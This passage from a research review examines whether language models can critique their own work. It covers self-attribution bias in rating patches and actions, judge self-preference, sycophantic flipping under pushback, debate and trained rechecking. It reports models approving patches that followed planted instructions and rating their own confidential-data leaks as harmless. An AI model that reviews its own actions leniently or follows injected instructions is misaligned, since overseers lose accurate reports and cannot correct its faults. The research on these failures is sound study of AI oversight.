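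| Gemma-3-12B, mathematics | 9 | 29 | No tool role | 29 |
| Phi-4-14B, mathematics | 6 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| Qwen3-30B, mathematics | 16 | 15 | 16 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, generated logic puzzles | 0 | 24 | 17 | 19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, generated logic puzzles | 0 | 28 | 8 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple-choice logic | 20 | 22 | 25 | 24 |

At least one new label raised the count significantly in 10 of the 12 rows, or nine after correcting for the number of comparisons. The two exceptions, gpt-oss-20B and the multiple-choice logic test, had high baselines and so less room to improve. With 30 tasks per row, a difference of two or three tasks means little. The memory label usually worked best in mathematics and the user-message label in the generated puzzles, while the tool label barely helped Llama in mathematics.

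The copy also shows the agent which claim to look at, which could explain the gain even if the label had no effect. Chen, Su and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics tasks. A second copy inside the agent's own reasoning raised the count only from 5 to 7, compared with 21 for a copy in memory. Setting the copy apart with brackets or other markers, without a role label, gave 10 to 12. A system message with a nonsense word in place of "memory" gave 9. Part of the effect therefore comes from presenting the claim separately, and much of the rest depends on the word "memory", not just on the message's role. Vague warnings that earlier thoughts or arithmetic might be wrong lowered the count to 1 and 0.

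On the mathematics tasks, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B rejected the wrong claim in only 17% and 0% of baseline runs, respectively, but reached the right final answer in 77% and 70%. They had often worked out the right value without mentioning the mistake, so failing to reject a claim didn't always mean relying on it. None of the labels changed final accuracy significantly. If a critic's job is to report faults to someone else, it still fails when it doesn't mention the mistake, but counting unrejected claims in the baseline overstates how often the error would have spoiled the result.

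In a companion experiment, Chen, Su and colleagues used tasks that Qwen2.5-72B had already solved correctly and inserted a wrong claim into the model's own reasoning. The model adopted the claim in its final answer 83% of the time, compared with at most 3.3% when the same claim came from a user, a tool or memory.

The experimenters could copy out the wrong claim because they knew which one it was. A developer reviewing a real plan doesn't know this, so the large gains in the table are better evidence of what causes the failure than of how much relabelling would help.

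Training a model to reason doesn't always remove the effect. DeepSeek-R1 rejected the wrong claim in all 57 trials, whatever the label, but Qwen3-30B, tested with reasoning on, still improved from 16 to 25 when the claim came from memory.

### Models that rate their own code and actions

Most of the errors in these two studies came from outside the model being tested. Khullar and colleagues had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do their own work in most settings and then rate it, and compared three formats.

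- Same turn: the model writes a code change (a patch) and rates it in one reply.
- Previous turn: the patch appears as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- Fresh context: the patch appears in a user's message at the start of a new conversation.

The coding tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with tests that check whether a patch works. In a second set of coding tasks, comments planted in the code led the model to write insecure code, such as a patch open to a database attack. The computer-use tasks involved phishing emails, malware warnings and a simulated company whose assistant could leak confidential documents.

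On the SWE-bench tasks, Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones, using AUROC (here the chance that a working patch is rated above a failing one). When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.89 in the same turn as the patch, and 0.92 in a later turn (the previous-turn format).

The ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working ones, so requiring a higher score cannot fully restore the lost accuracy. A uniform rise would have left the AUROC unchanged, and a developer could have corrected for it with a higher threshold. The same model separated the patches almost perfectly when they appeared in a new conversation, so it had the knowledge it needed to judge them.

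The bias also affected decisions. In one setting, it made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a planted instruction. In the simulated company, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a real leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large shifts towards more caution were five to ten times rarer.

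When Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the security of code, more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. This need not conflict with Tsui's result for reasoning models, because the two experiments test different things. Tsui's models had to recover from an inserted mistake in a problem with a short, definite answer, while Khullar's had to rate finished work they had produced themselves. A model can be good at recovering from mistakes and still rate its own work leniently.

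### Why stored test cases hide the bias

Developers often test a reviewer on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models. Khullar and colleagues found that such a test can miss the bias, even if the examples appear in the conversation as the reviewer's own work. Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC on GPT-5's patches was 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats. In comparisons of many pairs of models on code, ratings likewise rose mainly when the rater had actually written the patch.

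The format alone therefore doesn't produce the full effect. The model must also have written the work itself, perhaps because it somehow recognises its own output. If a developer chooses an approval threshold on stored examples and then lets the model review its own patches, the developer will expect an AUROC of 0.99 but may get one nearer 0.9, with more failing patches above the threshold.

This pattern doesn't hold in the 200 phishing, malware and similar scenarios, where attributing the actions to the model under test changed its ratings even though it had produced none of them. Khullar and colleagues also used short, simple tasks, and it is unclear how large the bias is after hours of work in an agent session.

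### Stating the author in words

A prompt can also name the author. When Khullar and colleagues told models in a fresh context that a patch was their own or another model's, average risk ratings typically shifted by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. Ratings shifted much more when the patch appeared as the model's own reply.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, seem to disagree. They asked ten recent models to choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, then had the models rate the selections. Labelling a selection "your own" instead of "another language model" raised its score by 0.43 on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had made it. Some models, such as Claude Opus 4.7, mainly raised the scores of work labelled as their own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered the scores of work labelled as another model's.

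The two results are closer than they look. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, and half a point is 5% of a 0-to-10 range. Chae and colleagues collected 4,800 ratings, enough to detect a small effect. Their task also had no right answer, which may let a label influence the score more. When they repeated the experiment with research proposals, the label raised the overall score by only 0.2 on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered the feasibility score.

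Telling a model that it wrote an argument can also turn it against its earlier answer. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models read an argument against an answer they had given. On average, they changed their answer 7.1 percentage points more often when told that they had written the argument themselves in an earlier session. A model may therefore give extra weight to text labelled as its own, whether the text supports its answer or opposes it.

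### Choosing one's own text over another's

Self-preference is the tendency of a judge model to choose its own answer over another model's too often, even when neither is labelled. It differs from self-attribution bias, in which the rating of a single piece of work changes depending on whether the conversation presents it as the model's own or someone else's. Moving an answer to a new session removes that presentation, but self-preference may remain because the answer still reads like the judge's own writing.

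An early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), found that models that were better at recognising their own news summaries also favoured them more strongly. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri pointed out in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) that the study did not compare the models' verdicts with those of human judges.

Wataoka and colleagues tested eight models on 33,000 conversations in which people had chosen between two models' replies. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models.

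Wataoka and colleagues explained the bias by familiarity, which they measured by perplexity, or how unexpected a text is to a model. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model. Most of the open models they tested gave low-perplexity replies higher marks than people did, and to a similar extent whether or not the judge had written them. On this view, a judge favours its own text only because it favours any text that resembles its own. The researchers could not test this explanation on GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias, because they could not obtain its perplexities.

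Familiarity doesn't seem to fully explain why judges favor their own text. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measures self-preference with a ratio that equals 1 when there is none. Among the quarter of texts most familiar to each judge, the ratio was still 1.48 on a coding test, though only 1.03 on a health test. The bias was also stronger when the judge correctly identified the text as its own.

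A model that writes better answers than its rivals should often prefer its own, so the gap between the scores a judge gives its own answers and those it gives other models' answers mixes bias with quality, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by using tasks with known answers and looking at pairs in which exactly one answer was right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. The first figure is high despite this because the model's own answer was rarely the wrong one.

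A judge that believes a wrong answer would choose it even without favouring its own work, so the 86% could reflect either favouritism or error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. Judges often chose that one too. Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of the self-preference in earlier experiments to the judges' uncertainty about hard questions. The remainder varied between models, and was about half of the measured preference for Gemma-2-9B on general requests.

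Since models often share wrong answers, the replacement may sometimes have matched the answer the judge would have given. The test cannot distinguish these cases from ones where the judge was uncertain, but the judge's choice does not depend on who wrote the answer in either case. Chae and colleagues reached a similar result with unlabelled story selections. Self-preference disappeared once they allowed for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

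Much of the harm attributed to self-preference therefore comes from ordinary correlated error, in which the judge cannot solve the problem and so cannot recognise the right solution. Hiding the author's name does not prevent this. Chen, Wei and colleagues kept the answers anonymous when they measured the 86%. They found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned before giving a verdict, especially in mathematics and coding.

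### What a fresh context can remove

A fresh context removes the role label that marks a plan as the model's own, along with the reasoning and commitments that led to it. On GPT-5's patches, this raised the AUROC from about 0.9 to 0.99. A developer whose agent reviews its work in the same conversation can get this benefit by moving the review to a fresh context, without changing the model.

Presenting a mistake as someone else's helps much less when the model would make the same mistake again. Tsui took wrong answers that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had given in earlier tests and showed them to the same models as a user's work. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. They did far better on planted errors, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts when tasks differ in difficulty. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, recovered from 90% of the errors planted in school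 mathematics but only 6% of its own errors in a set that included competition problems.

Those low figures are a minimum for what a fresh context can do, because the model had to find the right answer to count as a success, whereas a critic only has to notice that something is wrong. The models were also small. The 0.99 is for GPT-5, a far stronger model, but on an easier task, since it only had to rate the patches, not correct them. How much a fresh context helps in practice probably depends on how many of a model's errors come from missing knowledge, which will differ between models and tasks.

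The wording of the text under review may affect how readily a new session accepts a false premise in it. Chen, Su and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim from memory 3.3% of the time by default, but 70% of the time when prompted to treat the memory as true and not to verify it. Similarly, a reviewer that has never seen the original conversation might be more likely to accept a wrong database address if the migration plan calls it "already verified".

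## Prompting a model to attack its own answer

Moving a review to a fresh context hides who wrote the plan, but it doesn't instruct the critic to look for flaws. Many users add that instruction by asking "Are you sure?", telling the model to find the flaw, or having it argue the other side. In most experiments, this adversarial re-prompting mainly makes the model object more often, to right answers as well as wrong ones. It does not make the critic's errors independent of the proposer's. It helps most when it leads the model to do work it skipped the first time or redo work it rushed.

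### Ways of asking for an attack

The prompt "Are you sure?" gives the model no reason to doubt its answer. "Find the flaw in this plan" implies that there is one. A devil's advocate prompt tells the model to argue against an answer whatever its merits. Users can also assign roles. *Debate or Vote* (2025), for example, gave copies of a model roles such as mathematician, programmer and lawyer. In a debate, several copies answer a question, read each other's answers and reasoning, and answer again. The debate usually ends with a vote.

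In a premortem, the model is told that the plan has already failed and asked what went wrong. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) recommends asking for the most likely failure, the most dangerous one and the biggest hidden assumption. In the database example, asking about assumptions might lead the model to check which database the address belongs to. The tutorial also suggests restating the plan in its strongest form first, because a premortem on a weakened version finds faults the plan doesn't have. However, the model may repair the plan without saying so while restating it, and then approve that version instead of the original.

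There is little direct evidence on premortems. In the closest test, Lu and colleagues prompted GPT-5.4 to anticipate failures before it wrote its kitchen plans. Over 100 tasks, the prompt cut failures by 1.48 per plan, but it cut irreversible failures by only 0.18 per plan, from 0.55. The prompt also contained structured checks, so the result doesn't show what the model would think of if told only that the plan had failed.

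Some designers try to limit needless objections. The review prompt in *PreFlect* (2026), a method in which an agent criticises its plan before acting, allows at most two objections, and only to errors that would cause failure.

### When an objection is evidence

An attack is informative only if the critic objects more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Take 100 plans again, 70 right and 30 wrong, and suppose that a critic told to attack them objects to 50% of the right plans and 60% of the wrong ones. That makes 35 objections to right plans and 18 to wrong ones. Of the 53 plans with an objection, 18 are wrong, or 34%. The chance that a plan was wrong was already 30% before the review, so the objection adds almost nothing. In terms of odds,

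P(wrong | objection) / P(right | objection) = (0.60 / 0.50) × (30 / 70) ≈ 0.51.

As with an acceptance, the strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two rates, which is 1.2 here. Surviving the attack is also weak evidence, since 12 of the 47 plans without an objection (26%) are wrong.

Counting only the errors found leaves out this critic's objections to right plans. Without the instruction to attack, the critic in the report's first example objected to 12 of the 30 wrong plans and 7 of the 70 right ones. With it, the critic rejects six more wrong plans and 28 more right ones. If it repeats all the earlier objections, it newly rejects a third of the wrong plans that the ordinary critic had passed and 44% of the right ones. Picking the same number of extra plans at random would, on average, have caught more wrong plans and rejected fewer right ones.

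Signal detection theory, which *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applies to language models, separates a critic's ability to tell right from wrong from its threshold for objecting. Let H be the share of wrong plans it objects to and F the share of right ones. The ability, called sensitivity, is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A critic that lowers its threshold raises H and F together and leaves d′ unchanged.

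| Critic | Objections to right plans, of 70 | Objections to wrong plans, of 30 | Chance that a plan with an objection is wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 7 | 12 | 63% | 1.0 |
| Same ability, lower threshold | 15 | 18 | 55% | 1.0 |
| Attack in the example | 35 | 18 | 34% | 0.25 |

A user who wants a lower threshold for rejecting plans can tell an ordinary critic to reject a plan when in doubt. An attack reduces a blind spot only if it improves the critic's ability to recognise the proposer's errors.

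More demanding review prompts often greatly change a model's threshold for rejecting an answer. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), GPT-4o judged whether short programs met their requirements. When the prompt also asked it to explain its verdict, the number of bad programs it accepted on one benchmark fell from 19 to 0, but the number of good programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451.

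A model's threshold for rejecting an answer can move even without a request for criticism. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes models that approved or rejected recommendations shown with increasingly detailed traces of the work behind them. As the traces grew more detailed, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70, while d′ stayed between about 2.4 and 2.7. One of the models, Qwen3-Next-80B, rejected 58% of correct recommendations with no trace and 96% with a trace that included a flawed verification, though its ability to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones changed little.

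Where the critique instruction appears also matters. *Knowing When to Critique* (2025) put it directly into the prompt for generating an answer, where it applied to sound and unsound answers alike. The accuracy of Self-Refine, which repeatedly critiques and revises an answer, fell by 76% in relative terms on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

### Early results and the answer key

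Early studies reported large gains from telling a model to review its answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some of these gains depended on an answer key. Their models answered a question, reviewed the answer, and used the review to answer again, for up to two rounds. One version used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as the answer was right, while in the other the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

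| Model and test | First answer | Loop stopped by the answer key | Two rounds without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The stopping rule revealed information from the answer key, because it blocked revision of every right answer and gave the model further attempts only at questions it had got wrong. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. Two random guesses among the remaining four would fix half of GPT-3.5's errors and raise its score to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it achieved, so most of the gain requires no ability to critique answers.

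Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 lost 34 points on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues suggest that the test's wrong options often look relevant and that a request for review may push the model towards one of them. They tried three review prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, including one that said the answer could be correct or incorrect, and none raised accuracy on either test. GPT-4-Turbo lost at most three points on 200 questions after two rounds, which could be chance, but Llama 2 lost at least 20 points with every prompt.

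A weak first prompt can also make self-critique look more helpful than it is. An earlier study reported that self-critique raised the score from 44% to 67% on a task that required writing text containing a given set of concepts, but the critique prompt explained the task better than the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues put fuller instructions in the original prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-critique lowered this to 75.1%.

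The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes* found both problems in other work published up to May 2024. It argues that a fair test should give the proposer the best available prompt and all the information the critic can use. Its negative verdict on general tasks applies to the models and methods of that period. Bohnet and colleagues later showed in planning experiments, without using an answer key to stop the loop, that a critique with specific instructions can do much better on a suitable task.

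### When pushback leads to new work

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used about 760,000 replayed conversations to measure how eleven recent models respond to pushback. Each conversation contained a question, an answer and one line from the user, then a request for a final answer. A control version left out the user's line. The effect of a line is the share of answers that changed with it minus the share that changed without it.

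On 240 short moral scenarios, asking "Are you sure?" led models to change fewer than 3% more answers than the control did, on average. Stronger challenges, such as "I don't think your answer is right", raised the share of changed answers by about 8 percentage points, and stating the opposite opinion raised it by 12 or 13. Some new models hardly responded. GPT-6 Astra changed its answer in 2 of 24,000 replays of its first answers, both times after "Are you sure?". When a model changes its answers this rarely, asking the question does almost nothing to improve them, however many are wrong.

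Pushback also had the most effect when the model was unsure. An opposing opinion changed the model's answer about 40 percentage points more often when its repeated samples were divided than when they all agreed. If mistakes follow the same pattern, pushback will mostly change answers that another sample might have changed anyway, and will less often change errors that the model repeats every time.

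The moral scenarios have no answer key, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems in which a rule repeatedly updates two counters. The model had to determine whether one counter ended above or below a threshold. When told "I don't think your answer is right", Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than its right ones. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference was only 4 points and could have been chance. When the user was fairly confident of the opposite answer, Haiku changed right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones.

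Sonnet showed new calculations in 15% of its replies when it got no pushback, and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite forms of pushback. At least 84% of the replies with new calculations ended with the right answer. But Haiku often just changed its answer. In one example, it said it was recalculating, showed no calculations, and gave a new wrong number.

For Sonnet, then, pushback worked as a request to redo the problem. Some of its original answers were guesses made after it stopped a calculation partway, so the second attempt used ability that the first had left unused. Huang and Zhang ran Sonnet without its reasoning mode, which might have let it finish some of these calculations before its first answer. The question also had only two possible answers, so switching from a wrong answer gave the right one.

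A second experiment shows that a written derivation can make a model less likely to correct an error. Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet's answer with either a correct derivation or one with a single planted slip. After "I don't think your answer is right", Sonnet corrected 57% of the wrong derivations and abandoned 6% of the correct ones. After "Are you sure?", the figures were 38% and 4%. With either prompt, Sonnet was about 9.5 times as likely to correct a wrong derivation as to abandon a correct one, compared with 1.2 times in the invented example, so a change of answer was strong evidence of an error. But Sonnet left many errors uncorrected, and it corrected the wrong answer 29 to 41 percentage points less often when a derivation supported it than when it stood alone. Because the slips were planted, the experiment doesn't show how well Sonnet finds the mistakes it tends to make itself.

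*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a similar divide among critics in debates. Critics that reached a correct verdict worked through the problem again in 95% to 100% of their reviews. When critics wrongly approved an answer, they accepted the proposer's framing instead of checking it in 85% to 100% of reviews. These are correlations, but they suggest that telling a critic to solve the problem again is more useful than telling it to be harsh. The critic will still miss the error if it arrives at the same wrong answer.

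### Arguments for a wrong answer

A model told to play devil's advocate can usually produce an argument whether or not the answer has a flaw. *Who Flips?* tested this by telling seven models to argue for wrong options on 2,052 multiple-choice questions. The average refusal rate was 13%, and GPT-5.1 refused 0.1% of the time. Models refused 1.8 percentage points more often on questions they answered correctly than on those they got wrong. A model's ability to argue against an answer is therefore almost no evidence that the answer is wrong.

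The researchers then asked the questions in a fresh session. If a model answered correctly, they showed it an argument for a wrong option, without saying who had written it or expressing any disagreement of their own. Qwen3.5-35B gave up 17.5% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 23.4%, Llama-3.3-70B 75.8% and Llama-3.1-8B 97.3%. On average, models gave up 21% of their correct answers in elementary mathematics but 81% on moral disputes, where they had less to check an argument against.

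Arguments from other models worked about as well as a model's own. With ten-sentence arguments, the average flip rate was 50.2% for a model's own arguments and 48.6% for other models' arguments. The model facing the argument accounted for 77% of the variation in flip rates, and the model that wrote it accounted for 12%. The models that were hardest to persuade also tended to write the most persuasive arguments, so a strong model can argue effectively for a wrong answer.

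These figures measure only the harm done by adversarial arguments. *Who Flips?* did not test whether arguments for the right option would correct wrong answers, so its flip rates cannot show how well the models separate good objections from bad ones. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning.

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) told 23 open-weight models that several other models unanimously gave a different answer. Sometimes the model was right and the group wrong, and sometimes the reverse. They measured resistance as the share of right answers a model kept, and receptivity as the share of wrong answers it corrected.

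Five prompts meant to reduce conformity, including a devil's advocate prompt, all traded off resistance against receptivity. On each of three tests, the results for these prompts and for no special prompt lay close to a straight line (R² between 0.80 and 0.90). The strongest published prompt raised resistance by 7.9 percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and lowered receptivity by 15.3. One prompt explicitly asked the model to decide on the merits and favour neither side, but it lay on the same line. The prompts changed how readily models gave way without changing how well they chose when to do so.

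Asking the model to work through the question before answering was a partial exception. On MMLU, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On harder science questions and factual recall, where the models could not reliably derive the answer, it raised one measure but lowered the other, as the rest of the instructions did. As with Sonnet's arithmetic, the instruction helped when it produced new evidence that the model could check.

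An attack can also miss an error completely. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in which more than 80 agents, some of them dedicated adversarial reviewers, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a serious flaw. A single test of the software then showed that the flaw did not exist.

Adversarial prompts may be more useful for improving a proposer than for judging a particular plan. *CAP-CoT* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses one model in three roles. A solver answers a problem, a challenger writes a plausible but flawed solution, and a feedback agent compares the two and revises both prompts. After two or three cycles, only the solver is used. The paper reports higher accuracy and less variation between runs on six benchmarks. But the challenger can plant only errors that the model can come up with, and less variation between runs can also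 mean that the remaining errors repeat more often.

### Debate between copies and between models

Debate gives each copy of a model specific objections to answer, but it also exposes each copy to the others' mistakes. Debate takes several model calls, so a fair comparison is with a simple vote that uses a similar number of calls. Huang and colleagues made this comparison with three copies of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K.

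| Responses per question | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate did improve on a single answer, which scored 76.7%, but independent samples improved on it more.

Later work mostly agrees. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies of systems in which models exchange messages. Of 123 comparisons in which such a system beat a single answer, 53 no longer showed an advantage over several independent samples. Against sampled or budget-matched alternatives, the systems were 4.2 percentage points less accurate on average. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this average may make such systems look worse than they are across the field. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found debate slightly ahead of voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. In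 *Debate or Vote*, voting mostly matched debate even when the debating copies were assigned different roles.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether debate makes errors more alike. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured this with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, which debated 250 difficult multiple-choice questions over three rounds. Debate and voting were about equally accurate, but all five copies agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions after debate, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. A user who trusted unanimous answers would have accepted about seven times as many wrong ones after debate.

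In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) saw how this happens in teams of ten copies of a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In some settings, copies adopted the most common answer among their peers up to 85.5% of the time. Often, at least one copy had the right answer, but the team voted for another. Teams whose copies each revised their answers alone were at least as accurate as teams that debated, and debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Both experiments used small models, and larger ones may be harder to sway.

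In theory, copies that all see the same prompt should also add little. As with the repeated critiques in Brilliant's bound, their messages cannot contain information about the answer that was not already available to them, though discussion can still help them use it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists three ways around this limit: giving the copies different evidence, adding an outside check, or using models with less correlated errors. None is guaranteed to work. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for a four-option question among five copies of Llama, they found the right answer 18% of the time after debate, below the 25% expected from guessing. One copy with all the evidence found it 92.5% of the time.

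Mixing models can reduce the overlap in their errors without improving the result much. Pairing the Llama model with Qwen2.5 7B lowered the correlation between their errors by 0.175, but raised the vote's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. A different model can also pass on its own mistakes. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, one wrong peer overturned 11% of a model's correct MMLU answers, and four overturned 23%. A single correct dissenter reduced the damage, which is a reason to keep at least one answer that no model has revised after reading the others.

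### Second estimates from one person

People can benefit from opposing their own first answer. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), the psychologists Vul and Pashler asked people factual questions with numerical answers, such as what share of the world's airports is in the United States, and then asked for a second guess. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. A second guess made immediately gave about a tenth of the benefit of another person's guess, and one made three weeks later gave about a third.

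In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009), Herzog and Hertwig asked participants to estimate the dates of historical events. They then told some participants to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to make a second estimate. Averaging the two estimates improved accuracy more for this group than for people who simply estimated again. The instruction apparently led people to draw on knowledge they had not used the first time.

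The benefit in the human results came from averaging two estimates, which works even when the second is worse, as long as its errors differ from those of the first. When a user asks a model "Are you sure?", the second answer usually replaces the first. A user also cannot average an approval and a rejection of a plan to delete a database. The human results therefore support keeping both answers and investigating the disagreement more than trusting the second answer.

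None of the studies described here ran the equivalent test on a language model. The study of numerical estimates found a correlation of 0.906 between the errors of two ordinary samples from one model, which makes two samples worth about 1.05 independent ones. If telling the model to assume that its first estimate was wrong reduced the correlation to 0.5, two estimates would be worth 1.33. The test would need little more than the same questions and one extra prompt.

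The missing measurement for plans is the share of errors missed in a neutral review that the model still misses when told to attack the plan. The comparison would need a second neutral review as a control, because any repeated run may catch something new. Both conditions would also need the same rate of false rejections, and the errors would have to be the model's own. Without these controls, the model could find more errors because it ran again or had a lower threshold for calling something an error, even if its blind spot was unchanged.

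## Models trained to check their own reasoning

Training, unlike prompting, changes a model's weights, so it could in principle remove a blind spot that no prompt can. It could also make the model check more often but still miss the same errors. The evidence mostly supports the second outcome when the reward depends only on the final answer. Training the model directly on checking makes its verdicts more accurate, but requires labels from an answer key or from people.

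### How rewards for answers produce rechecking

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on problems with an answer key. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation, the model writes several solutions to a problem and a program compares each final answer with the key. The reward r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage of solution j is

A_j = (r_j − μ) / σ,

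where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes the words of a solution more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two solutions out of eight are right, each of those has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58.

This formula does not directly reward checking. But if a model writes "wait", rechecks a step and fixes a slip, its solution is more likely to be right, and training then reinforces the check along with the rest of the solution. Training equally reinforces a needless check in a solution that would have been right anyway. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent during training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found similar reflection in the same base model before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement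 learning, more reflection did not necessarily mean higher accuracy. In *REA-RL* (2025), a reward for short solutions sharply reduced reflection on easy problems but not on hard ones.

Under this formula, if all eight solutions are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Errors that the model makes in every sample therefore produce no training signal until at least one sample gets the problem right, and these are the errors it is most likely to miss when it checks its own work.

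### What the rechecks change

A reasoning trace often contains an answer long before it ends. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured what the rest of the trace contributes. A language model marked each line that stated or trivially implied an answer, without judging whether the answer was right. People checked 426 of these candidate answers in 100 traces and agreed with 94% of the markings. A program then compared each candidate with the answer key. The study counted the text between one candidate and the next as a reflection.

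The eight models had between 7 and 685 billion parameters, and each wrote 3,427 traces on five mathematics tests. Over 90% of reflections confirmed the existing answer, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% of reflections replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

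These shares understate how well the checking works, because most first answers were right and needed no correction. The share of wrong first answers that the model later fixes is more informative. Kang and colleagues' experiment on saving tokens allows an estimate of that share for one model, Qwen3-8B. They used a small detector to end the model's reasoning at the first candidate answer and compared the resulting accuracy with that of the full trace.

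| Test | Wrong when stopped at the first answer | Wrong after the full trace | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 5.6% | 2.6% | 54% |
| AMC | 10.0% | 7.0% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 22.1% | 17.9% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 35.0% | 29.2% | 17% |
| Olympiad Bench | 23.1% | 19.8% | 14% |

Continuing to reason removed over half of the errors on the easiest test but less than a fifth on the three hardest. Eckhardt and Lee's statistical model predicts this pattern when the same tasks are hard for both the proposer and the critic.

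Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning and found that it hardly changed how much reflection improved accuracy. The accuracy of the first answer rose by 7.7 points in one model and 4.6 in the other, while the gain from later reflection rose by 0.1 and 0.3 points. Training on examples of successful correction did not help either. They fine-tuned two other models on traces for about 6,000 problems and varied the share of traces that contained a correction from none to all. In every version, a wrong candidate answer had a 4% to 6% chance of being followed by a right one.

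*First Try Matters*, however, counts only checks made after the first complete answer. If a model corrects a wrong intermediate value before writing any answer, this method would record a better first try, so some of the gain in first answers could come from better checking.

*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines checks of intermediate results. GPT-5 labelled the steps in the traces of several reasoning models and judged whether each recheck had found a mistake. About 85% to 95% of rechecks only confirmed the earlier result. The remaining 5% to 15% is still well above the 2% that Kang and colleagues found after the first answer. At a rate of 5%, a trace with 20 rechecks would contain one correction on average. The objection therefore has some force, and it fits Tsui's finding that reasoning models recover well from errors planted in their own replies. But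 neither study reports how many wrong intermediate results the rechecks passed, which is the figure needed to identify a blind spot.

Checks that a model makes after answering look weak in other work too. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that these checks corrected five of DeepSeek-R1's failed answers, all by fixing the format. For QwQ, another reasoning model, they corrected none and made three correct answers incorrect.

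### Training the check itself

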